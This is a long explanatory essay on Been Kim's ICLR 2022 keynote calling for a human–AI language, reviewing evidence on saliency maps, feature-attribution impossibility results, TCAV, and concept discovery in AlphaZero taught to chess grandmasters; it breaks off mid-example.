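# Been Kim's ICLR 2022 keynote "Beyond interpretability" and the case for a human–AI language

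## What did Been Kim argue in her ICLR 2022 keynote?

In her invited talk "Beyond interpretability: developing a language to shape our relationships with AI", the computer scientist Been Kim argued that researchers should study AI systems as scientific objects and work towards a language through which people can learn from them. Kim, then a staff research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, gave the talk at the tenth International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an annual machine-learning conference held online from 25 to 29 April 2022 (DeepMind, 2022).

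Researchers in her field, interpretability, try to explain to people how an AI model reaches its outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce an answer, such as "zebra". This needs explaining because training adjusts the arithmetic automatically from examples, so no programmer wrote down a reason for the answer. A pattern of numbers inside the network that stands for an input or an idea is called a representation, and interpretability researchers try to connect these patterns with something a person can follow.

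Three years before the keynote, Kim had described a more modest aim. In a 2019 interview, Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, she divided the field into a scientific branch, which examines networks in detail, and a branch for responsible use, where she had done most of her work. For responsible use, she compared a model to a chainsaw, since someone who wants to cut down a tree needs the safety instructions but not the engineering. In her view, people could understand a model well enough to use it by confirming that it reflected what experts already knew. A doctor would want a cancer classifier to respond to "fused glands", a sign that doctors look for, and not to a bluish tint in the images. She added that medical experts wanted to test their own list of concepts rather than have a machine supply them.

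In the abstract of her 2022 ICLR keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, Kim still wanted explanatory tools, but the ultimate goal was now a language that would let people "learn from and be inspired by AI". The change matters because checking a model against expert knowledge can confirm only what experts already know. If the model used a diagnostic sign that no doctor had thought of, the sign would look like a fault in the model.

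### Why she wanted a change of method

Kim had also lost confidence in some of the field's standard tools, and she co-wrote much of the evidence against them. These feature attribution tools score each part of an input, such as each pixel, by its supposed importance to a prediction. A saliency map shows the scores as an image. The page for a podcast interview about the keynote, TWIML AI's *Studying Machine Intelligence with Been Kim* (2022), lists two of the papers criticizing these tools, but Kim explained what their failures meant to her most fully in later lectures.

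In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether the maps depended on the network at all. They took trained image classifiers, replaced the learned weights with random numbers layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced maps that did not change no matter how much of the network they randomised. Integrated Gradients kept the visible outline of the bird in the picture, although the signs of the scores no longer matched. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. An edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced images strikingly similar to those from the failing methods.

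Kim's retellings are broader than the paper. In an essay from the end of 2022, *Google Brain researcher Been Kim envisions a scientific approach to interpretability*, she wrote that nobody can tell the explanations of an untrained model from those of a trained one, but this is true of only some methods.

The next experiments used training data with planted faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird against sky and every dog against bamboo, so the network learned to rely on the background. It classified sky and bamboo scenes with no animals in them with 97 percent accuracy. The maps correctly highlighted the background. They did much worse when the researchers flipped a tenth of the labels, because the maps for a mislabelled image looked nearly the same as the maps for that image with its correct label. The researchers then asked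 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers judged the models mainly by their predictions, even though they could also see the maps, and some still recommended the model that relied on the background.

A user who already suspects that a model relies on the background can easily check for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore studied users who do not know which flaw to look for. Attribution and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective, especially for flaws that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, and attribution sometimes indicated a flaw that the model did not have. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges this finding with a common measure for explainers on the same task, and its subtitle claims that some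 of them may be effective.

The theoretical result arrived in December 2022, too late to be part of the keynote's case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, with Kim as a co-author, considered a user who wants to know how a model's output would change if one feature moved. Would a higher income raise an applicant's chance of a loan? They treated this as a hypothesis test in which the user sees only the attribution scores and must decide between two candidate behaviours, such as rising and falling. For the methods they studied, they proved that

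specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user correctly rejects and correctly keeps the starting hypothesis. A coin toss already achieves equality. The theorem has definite conditions:

- The method is complete. Its scores add up to the model's output for the example minus the model's average output over a set of reference inputs, the baseline.
- The method is linear. When a model is a plain sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends on its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, are both complete and linear.
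- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow either candidate behaviour near the example and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
- The baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- Sensitivity and specificity refer to the worst case over all models in the class.

The reason can be seen with a single feature, where completeness fixes the score as the output at the example minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the function only at points further from the example can change that average, so the score can take any value while the model's behaviour near the example stays the same. A model whose output rises with the feature near the example can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls.

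Because methods can do better in practice than a worst-case theorem implies, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods sometimes did well on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The theorem doesn't rule out every tool. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input, and a user can always query the model repeatedly. In one worked example, about 20,000 queries are enough to determine whether ten watermark pixels affect the output, with no false alarms and over 90 percent sensitivity, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* separately criticizes popular methods for assigning importance, even in simple linear models, to variables that have no statistical association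 with the target variable.

In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk at an alignment workshop, Kim (2023) blamed a hidden assumption that humans and machines share the same concepts. People can see pixels, so researchers built explanations out of pixels. She also concluded that researchers should set a measurable goal before building a tool. The evidence supports this second conclusion better. The theorem depends on completeness and remote baselines, and the remedy of querying the model uses the same pixels. Kim needed a separate argument for a gap between human and machine concepts, and the keynote had supplied one.

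### The argument for a language

Kim's argument centres on a diagram of two overlapping circles, H for what humans can represent and M for what machines can represent. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), the main published account of the talk, she expected some overlap but also many things that only one side can represent. M−H is the part that only machines can represent. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reprint the diagram in a later position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), and add that even the overlap is less certain than it looks, because a machine's notion of sentiment, for example, will probably differ from a person's on close inspection.

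Kim's example of M−H, the region that only machines can represent, was a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game struck commentators as "very strange" and changed the course of the game, which AlphaGo won. Kim wished for a way to ask the system how it had reached the move.

AlphaGo might have found its surprising winning move by examining more continuations than a person can, using ideas that any strong player would recognise, so the move does not by itself prove that AlphaGo had a concept that humans lack. Hewitt and colleagues write only that AlphaGo "may have had" a general pattern in view. Kim said in December 2023 that people can perhaps make sense of the move in retrospect, over pages of detail, but cannot generalise it. Whether people can generalise the move is a stricter test than whether it surprised them,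 because a player who has the concept behind a move should be able to find the next move of its kind.

Kim explained the next step most clearly in a March 2023 lecture that recapped the keynote, Kim (2023), in *Stanford CS224N NLP with Deep Learning*. Conversation requires a shared vocabulary, so the two circles must overlap, and more overlap makes for better conversation. The language is meant to widen that overlap, which was its stated goal in the 2022 talk. This argument risks being circular, because a language needs shared concepts and is also supposed to create them. Learning offers a way around the problem, since people acquire new concepts all the time by building on old ones. The argument therefore assumes that humans can learn at least some of M−H, an assumption Kim's team later tested with chess grandmasters.

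Kim did not claim to know what the language would look like, but thought it would probably not resemble any human language. She said it should reflect the nature of machines, as human languages reflect human nature, and should expand what people know, as move 37 expanded the knowledge of Go players. She also expected many languages instead of one, because construction work would need a completely different language from writing. On her website, Kim adds that the language must be "human-centered" and use concepts that make sense to people who know nothing about machine learning. This is in tension with the requirement that it reflect the nature of machines, because a vocabulary can express less of M−H the closer it stays to familiar concepts.

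In her ICLR abstract, Kim concedes that the language will be imperfect, as every language is, but claims it will still be useful. She predicts that, since human language shapes human thinking, this one will shape both people and future AI. The abstract does not explain how it would shape AI. Kim describes one route in her Stanford lecture, where she says that people who have learned new concepts can build machines that better fit human values and goals.

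After the keynote, Kim addressed why people would need a new language for systems that already answer in fluent English. In the abstract of a talk at a neuroscience conference, *Keynote Lecture*, Kim (2024) wrote that natural-language interfaces give an illusory feeling of communication, because seemingly insignificant changes to the input can alter the output. On this view, fluent answers show that people and these systems share words, but the concepts behind the words may differ.

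Kim's 2022 keynote emphasized what people could learn from machines. Communication from people to machines was secondary, appearing in her remark about shaping future AI and in the concept activation vector, her method of locating a human concept inside a network. In March 2023 she said explicitly that the work has to go both ways. A member of a Stanford audience had asked why researchers should not simply teach machines to describe their workings in human language. Kim replied that humans have no vocabulary for something like move 37, and that translating it into human terms would lose valuable knowledge.

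That December she gave her best illustration of the two-way version, the Korean word *jeong*. It names a feeling between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. An English speaker can understand that description and still be unable to use the word properly, because doing so requires knowing a good deal about Korean culture. "Untranslatable" here means that no short equivalent exists and that the listener must first learn something new. Kim then applied the example to machines, where the gap may be wider because a machine need not share even what people from different cultures have in common, such as having families and wanting to survive. Some human values may have no counterpart in M, and some of what machines represent may bear on those values in a form that nobody can yet read. In 2025, Hewitt and colleagues formalized both directions, using new words to convey human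 concepts to a model and a model's concepts to people.

### Machines as objects of science

Kim wanted researchers to learn what lies in M by studying machines the way other sciences study living things. In the 2022 abstract, she calls for studying them "in isolation and with humans", both to provide principles for building tools and to advance people's working relationship with AI. In her essay for 2023, she explains her reasoning by comparing interpretability to medicine. Drug developers rely on trial and error, but they use biology and genetics to decide where to look. Interpretability researchers also relied on trial and error, but they had no equivalent science to guide them.

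She called models "aliens" in that essay and, at Stanford, a new species. She listed methods from the life sciences for studying them: observing from a distance, intervening under controlled conditions, and operating on the internals. People can also prove theorems about a network, because it is a formal object. As an example of what such study yields, she cited a University of Tübingen finding that image networks respond more to texture than to shape. This finding affects how someone reads a saliency map. A highlighted outline of an elephant doesn't show that the network used the outline, because it may have used the texture of the skin.

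The Stanford lecture includes an example of controlled intervention. Kim's colleagues trained pairs of software agents to cook tomato soup together in a simple game. Each agent's decisions passed through a layer of labelled concepts, such as its partner's position and orientation. The researchers then interfered with one concept at a time. The score fell most when they disturbed the partner's orientation, which puzzled Kim at first because she had expected position to matter most. An agent turns towards the pot before walking there, so its orientation gives the earliest sign of its next move.

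Another result from the same lecture shows what can go wrong when engineering gets ahead of understanding. A popular technique for editing facts in language models first locates the layer that stores a fact and then changes that layer. In her slides, *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines*, Kim (2023) reports that the edits worked but the usual explanation of why they worked was wrong. The measured location of a fact had almost no relation to how well an edit there worked, while the choice of layer accounted for 94 percent of the variation in success.

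### Will the gap last?

All of this assumes that M−H will not disappear on its own. Hewitt and colleagues themselves present the opposing view, which starts from the fact that language models went from barely coherent paragraphs to good poetry and code within a few years, so the region that humans and machines share has grown quickly. On this view, if larger models trained on more data keep improving, the remaining differences should shrink and vanish, and nobody will need a special language.

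Their reply has two parts. First, current models retain oddities that people cannot reason about, such as a single meaningless word in a prompt that drastically changes the response. Second, the gap should widen as machines surpass human performance, because people do not know how to do what they cannot do. The diagram suggests a simpler answer. When M grows to take in more of H, the region that only humans have shrinks, but nothing in that process makes M−H smaller, and a more capable machine may well add to it. The second part of the reply is also weaker than it sounds. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic using concepts that schoolchildren understand, so superhuman performance alone does not show that a machine uses concepts people lack.

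Questioners at the December 2023 workshop asked whether the gap between H and M might be too large for Kim's programme. One supposed that people do learn some machine concepts, so that H grows to an enlarged "H plus", but worried that the concepts still outside it might include some that are vital for safety. Kim answered that H and M will never coincide, any more than two Koreans in a room agree on everything, and that some machine concepts may be beyond present human intelligence. She said the research community has to choose which ones to pursue, and suggested working on hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods, after chess. Her answer leaves no guarantee that people will learn the concepts that matter for safety. To choose those concepts, they would need some idea of what they are before learning them.

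Another audience member worried that people would reduce new, harder concepts to simpler, wrong ones, just as researchers constantly misread p-values. Kim said she had no answer, and that researchers should study humans as much as they study machines.

The questioner who had raised H plus also asked why she did not restrict M instead of expanding H. Kim took this to mean "why not learn M directly?" and replied that M is too big and time too short, which left the question unanswered. She had given part of an answer in 2019, when Quanta asked why developers do not build interpretable systems from the start, and she pointed out that opaque models were already everywhere and in important use. Restriction would also throw away what she hoped to gain, since a Go program confined to human concepts might never play move 37. Yet restriction can have little effect on performance. The soup-making agents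 made decisions through concepts that people had chosen and labelled, and they performed about as well as agents without that constraint. But the game was small and its useful concepts were obvious in advance, which a designer could not count on in medicine or science.

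## What did the experiments in the talk show?

According to AIhub, Kim used four bodies of work by herself and her colleagues to illustrate her two aims for the language, which were to reflect the nature of machines and to expand what people know. The four predate the talk and began as studies of visual perception, decision support, image classification and chess, so their findings are separate from what they prove about a shared language.

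### Completing a broken triangle

People shown only the three corners of a triangle still tend to see a whole triangle. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century called this tendency closure and considered it innate. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) asked whether closure could instead come from experience with ordinary scenes.

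They compared a network's representations of a complete triangle, of three corners in their proper positions (aligned), and of the same corners turned so that they no longer face each other (disordered). For each set of three images they computed

closure = similarity(aligned, complete) − similarity(disordered, complete),

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two representations. A positive score means that the aligned corners lie closer to the triangle inside the network than the disordered ones do. Because aligned corners would normally share more pixels with the triangle, the researchers always compared them with a triangle in a different position and at a different angle. They averaged the score over 768 sets.

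Inception, a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs, had a positive closure score, which rose as the visible parts of the sides grew longer. Closure in humans strengthens in the same way. Copies of the network trained on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels showed no closure. An untrained copy and a copy trained on real photographs with random labels both showed a weak effect.

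The copy trained on random labels could memorise its training images, but it learned nothing that would help it generalise to new ones. It still showed a weaker closure effect, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because even memorising requires a network to compress each image. Correct labels push a network towards features that the members of a category share, and this strengthened closure considerably. AIhub's report that machines fill in the triangle "only after they've been trained to generalise" is too strong, since the copy trained on random labels did so to some extent.

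Some of Inception's resemblance to human vision also comes from its design. It is a convolutional network, in which each unit responds to a small patch of the layer below. Engineers adopted this arrangement from the mammalian visual system. Small networks without this arrangement showed no closure, even when they classified photographs equally well.

In 2018, Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks do not perceive illusory contours. They added noise to incomplete rectangles and measured which pixels influenced whether a shape was judged "fat" or "thin". Pixels along the missing edges influence people's decisions but had no detectable effect on the network's. Kim and colleagues reply that closure should appear in internal representations, which this technique does not examine. They also accept that their own network would probably differ from people on Baker's test, and they do not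 offer it as a model of human vision. Both results can be true, because a network could get a positive closure score by registering how the corners face each other without representing the missing sides. Kim's study is evidence of some overlap between what humans and machines represent, but it involved no communication between them.

### Advice with a goal attached

A cooking game gave Kim some evidence for her claim that an imperfect language can still be useful. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) asked people to play a chef who has to deliver several meals on time. A planning program suggested the next step. Some players received only an instruction, such as "Chop the tomato", while others also received its goal, as in "Chop the tomato for the salad meal".

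The study had 75 players in five groups of 15. Two groups received accurate advice, one with goals and one without. Two more received noisy advice, again one with goals and one without, and the fifth group had no advice. For the noisy advice, the researchers replaced about 15 percent of the suggestions with a step from a different meal, so the mistakes looked reasonable. After a tutorial and a practice round, everyone played two games under their group's conditions and then a final game without help. The main measure was how late the meals were.

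While advice was available, players with accurate, goal-based advice did best, and were significantly less late than players with no advice or with noisy bare advice. Players who saw the goals also rejected more of the bad suggestions, although the difference was significant in only one of the two games.

In the final game, players who had trained with goal-based advice, whether accurate or noisy, did significantly better than players who had trained with noisy bare advice (p = 0.04 in each case). Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over players who had trained with accurate bare advice or had never had advice, so the difference may simply be that noisy bare advice is a poor way to train players. AIhub singles out this game as the surprise because players who had trained with noisy goal-based advice did as well as those who had trained with the accurate version. With 15 people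 in a group, however, the lack of a visible difference is weak evidence that the two versions are equally good.

The researchers had written human steps and goals into the program, and its advice was in English, so the game could not test whether people can understand a machine's own concepts. It does suggest that messages in a human–AI language would be more useful if they included their purpose, because the listener would then have a way to check them.

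### Asking a network about stripes

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, lets a person ask a network about a concept of the person's own choosing. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, described people and machines as working in different vector spaces, and an interpretation as a translation from the machine's space to the human one. To ask whether a classifier's "zebra" output is sensitive to stripes, a user follows these steps:

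1. Collect pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. In one of the paper's tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that a chosen layer produces.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary.
4. Take the vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.
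5. For each zebra photograph *x*, compute the directional derivative, S(*x*) = ∇h(f(*x*)) · *v*. Here f(*x*) is the layer's activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a zebra score. S(*x*) measures how fast that score rises when the activations move slightly towards "striped".
6. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(*x*) is positive.

A share near 1 means moving towards stripes nearly always raises the zebra score, and a share near 0.5 means stripes have no consistent influence.

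The following example uses invented numbers for a layer with two activations and four zebra photographs. The gradient measures how quickly the zebra score changes with each activation. For photograph A, the gradient is (2, 1), so the sensitivity along the vector (0.8, 0.6) is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2.

| Photograph | Gradient | S with *v* = (0.8, 0.6) | S with *v* = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
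| B | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.75** | **0.5** |

The last column shows what can happen when the user draws a different set of random pictures and the vector tilts by about 16 degrees. The value for photograph B changes sign, and an apparent influence of stripes disappears. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

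They also tested TCAV in a case where they had a good estimate of the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions gave an estimate of how much it relied on the picture. TCAV scores followed this estimate closely. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

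A medical test came closer to a conversation. A model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 often graded mild cases one level too high. TCAV showed that the model's output for grade 1 was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. The doctor who reviewed this result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. TCAV helped her see a likely cause of the error but gave her no way to correct the model.

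#### Can users trust the vector?

Much of the criticism came after the 2022 talk, and some of it concerns problems that researchers can fix. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the vector becomes steadier as the number of random pictures grows. The TCAV score often does not, because some photographs, like B in the example, have a sensitivity near zero that keeps changing sign. Averaging over many runs steadies the score, which supports the original remedy. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the yes-or-no count with a graded one, in which photograph B would count as roughly half. Under their assumptions, one vector fitted to all the examples can then match the average of many runs with no more variance.

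A steady vector can still point in the wrong direction. In one *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) experiment, the network was insensitive to the concept, so the correct score was 0.5, but vectors from the standard classifier could produce arbitrary scores. A simpler vector, the average activation for pictures of the concept minus the average for other pictures, is less affected by noise. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a concept's vector can be inconsistent between layers, mixed up with related concepts, and dependent on where the concept appears in the picture.

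Different example sets for the same concept can also produce quite dissimilar vectors, according to a finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues that Wenkmann and Garreau cite. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction, so Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept as a region of the network's internal space.

The most serious objection to using the vector in a shared language is that it may not represent what the user means. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a classifier to detect horses from a network's activations and collected pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a second classifier with those mistakes as its only examples of "horse". Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way detected the real concept with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for normal classifiers and 50 percent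 for guessing. Much of what a normal classifier learns may therefore be the concept's usual surroundings.

Kim and colleagues' significance test offers little protection against this error, because a "horse" vector that actually represents meadows will probably do so in all 500 runs. Their other check, sorting pictures by similarity to the vector and looking at the results, can expose such a mix-up. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, for example, pinstripes came first. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose stricter tests, such as whether the vector picks out the part of the image that contains the concept. They found that vectors that account for position match their concepts better.

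### Human concepts in a chess network

TCAV begins with a concept that a person already has, so by itself it cannot reveal a new one. In the talk, Kim used the example of AlphaZero, which had mastered chess without seeing a human game, to connect TCAV to learning from machines. If such a system shared some human concepts, people could start from those when looking for its other concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), including Kim and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for these shared concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

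AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, but the study examined only the network. The researchers wrote each concept as a function that assigns a number to a chess position. Many concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation uses human ideas such as king safety, and the team added 116 of their own. Using up to 100,000 positions from human games, they trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict each concept's value from the network's activations. They repeated this for each of 20 layers and at many points during the network's training. For comparison, they trained some probes on the raw board instead of the activations, and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

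Many concepts became readable as AlphaZero trained. By step 64,000 of a million, a probe in the middle of the network could account for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Whether the opponent threatened checkmate became more readable from layer to layer, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Other concepts were most readable in early layers, and a few were almost unreadable throughout. A second training run gave similar results.

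The probes' mistakes were also informative. The team examined the positions where the probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In 12 of them, the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish relies on its search to handle such captures, whereas AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of them. A chess player could therefore understand why the human-made and machine representations differed in these positions.

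#### Readable does not mean used

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish between whether a network encodes a concept and whether it uses that concept. A classifier's accuracy indicates the first, and TCAV's directional derivative is meant to test the second. The chess probes test only whether the network encodes a concept. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and that a probe may have found something that merely accompanies the human concept.

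Intervening would be a stronger test, but chess concepts are hard to separate. When a queen shields the king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so a researcher cannot change one fact without changing the other. The team did relate human concepts to AlphaZero's evaluation of positions. Piece counts predicted this evaluation with weights close to the values beginners learn, and material became important earlier in training than king safety and mobility. These results are also correlations, although they involve the network's output and not only its internal activity.

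#### Openings and Kramnik's assessment

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, while human players' first moves became more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, where 0 means always making the same move and 4.32 means choosing evenly among all 20 legal moves. Variety was 0.33 in the 135 recorded games from before 1800, nearly all of which began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and reached 1.87 in top-level play by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero's fell from 4.32 to between 2.76 and 3.02. Kim pointed out in the talk that AlphaZero ended with more variety than people, but this is not clear evidence of deeper insight, because the network began with nearly equal probabilities for every move and the training procedure deliberately added noise to keep its games varied.

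The training runs also differed from each other. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, two of four runs gave the Berlin defence about 90 percent probability as Black's reply, and the other two gave it less than 8 percent. Human players had long considered the Berlin slightly inferior until Kramnik championed it. A preference that changes with the random starting point is a poor basis for a lesson about chess, so anyone hoping to learn from a machine needs to check more than one run.

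Kramnik's assessment is the best evidence in the study that a person can describe what a machine has learned. Before seeing the other results, he received 100 games from each of three matches between successive versions of AlphaZero. In his view, the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 because it was better at valuing the pieces. The version at 64,000 was better at judging king safety, and the one at 128,000 was much better at judging which attacks would succeed. This order roughly matches the one the team found in AlphaZero's evaluations.

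He also thought that tactical skill came before positional skill, which depends on longer-term planning. To test this, the team had the versions play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from positional ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero gained an estimated 365 points on the Elo rating scale in the tactical games and 343 in the positional ones. Over the next doubling of steps, it gained 152 and 123 points. McGrath and colleagues call the difference marginal and the evidence circumstantial.

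Kramnik's descriptions use ordinary chess vocabulary and cover only the first eighth of the training. To look beyond familiar concepts, the team also broke the fully trained network's activations into 720 recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance. Some were easy to interpret, such as a count of the opposing pieces that could reach each square, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. They may represent ideas that people lack, or they may be by-products of the method, for instance of choosing the wrong number of patterns. Probes cannot settle the question, because they can find only concepts that someone has already defined.

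## Can people learn a concept that only a machine has?

Four chess grandmasters chose moves closer to AlphaZero's after studying examples that researchers had selected using its internal activity. This supports Kim's assumption that people can learn part of M−H, the region that only machines can represent. But the study was small and had no comparison group, so the players may have just got used to AlphaZero's style rather than learned particular concepts.

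Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including Kim, published the first version in 2023 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), keeps the keynote's H and M. It counts as superhuman both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they already have. A machine could have the second kind by combining familiar ideas in a new way.

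In December 2023, Kim explained the choice of chess. Good doctors disagree, so it is hard to say which of them should be taught or whether they have learned anything. Chess has ratings that identify the strongest players, and researchers can quiz them on positions.

### Searching without a definition

Instead of starting from a human definition, as a probe must, Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's preferences. Before each move, AlphaZero's search settles on one line of play. If a concept motivates that plan, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. The researchers therefore looked for a vector *v* such that

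*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are one layer's activations at step *t* of the chosen and rejected lines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has two activations. The chosen line produces (3, 1) and then (4, 2), and the rejected line produces (1, 2) and then (2, 2). The vector (1, 0) qualifies, because it scores 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The vector (0, 1) fails at the first step, where it scores 1 against 2.

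Among the vectors that qualify, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the inequality, so the search needs a minimum gap as well. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them might be arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off at later moves, so that fewer vectors would fit by chance.

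To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They focused on two late layers where AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than grandmasters' games. In layer 19, for example, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' games in 7,857.

### Two filters

Many of the resulting vectors represented known ideas or applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues first dropped every concept that they could not teach to a weaker network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the concept's test positions. For each concept, they collected positions in which its vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one, trained the earlier version to imitate the final version on some of them,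 and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students learned much less. However, the students trained on a concept outperformed them even when tested on random positions. The selected positions may therefore be good general chess lessons, regardless of the concept they share.

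The second filter was for novelty. The researchers broke down the activations from AlphaZero's games and from human games into basic directions, and tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions of each kind:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero directions.

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both filters.

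One weakness of the novelty score is that both errors are measured inside AlphaZero's network, which learned from AlphaZero's own games and may represent finer distinctions in them than in human games. An idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could also score high. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, since any new chess concept will be related to known ones such as sacrifices. They argue that a concept can still be new in how it applies to certain arrangements of pieces.

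### The grandmasters' scores

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. In the first phase, each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

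| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

The 2023 preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44 percent, which would be 7 of 16.

All four players improved, but the total gain is 11 puzzles, and the first player accounts for five of them. If the teaching had made no difference, all five of that player's correct answers would fall in the last phase only about 2 percent of the time. The second player's result is much less surprising, because at least seven of that player's 11 correct answers would fall in the last phase by chance about 21 percent of the time.

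Schut and colleagues also report that players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error looks too small. The 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, and with eight gains and two losses among them, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still suggestive but much weaker evidence.

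Kim said in a talk in December 2023 that there were some concepts none of the experts learned. But each player had a different set of concepts, so each of these was a concept that one player failed to learn from four examples. The concept may have been too hard, or the last four puzzles may have been harder than the first four. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the phases at random, which prevents systematic bias but does little to even out the difficulty of such small sets. They also mention overthinking as a possible influence. Since all 13 concepts had already passed the test with the weaker network, the failures suggest that a concept another network can learn may still be hard for a person to learn.

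### A queen for a knight and a bishop

One concept shows the difficulty the players faced. In one of the first-phase puzzles, a grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which means that White's ninth move puts a bishop on the square e3 (letters name the board's columns and numbers name its rows). The move is natural because it brings a piece into play and helps control the centre.

AlphaZero played 9.Bg5 instead. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to chase the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference from the grandmaster's position is that the black pawn is on h6 rather than h7.

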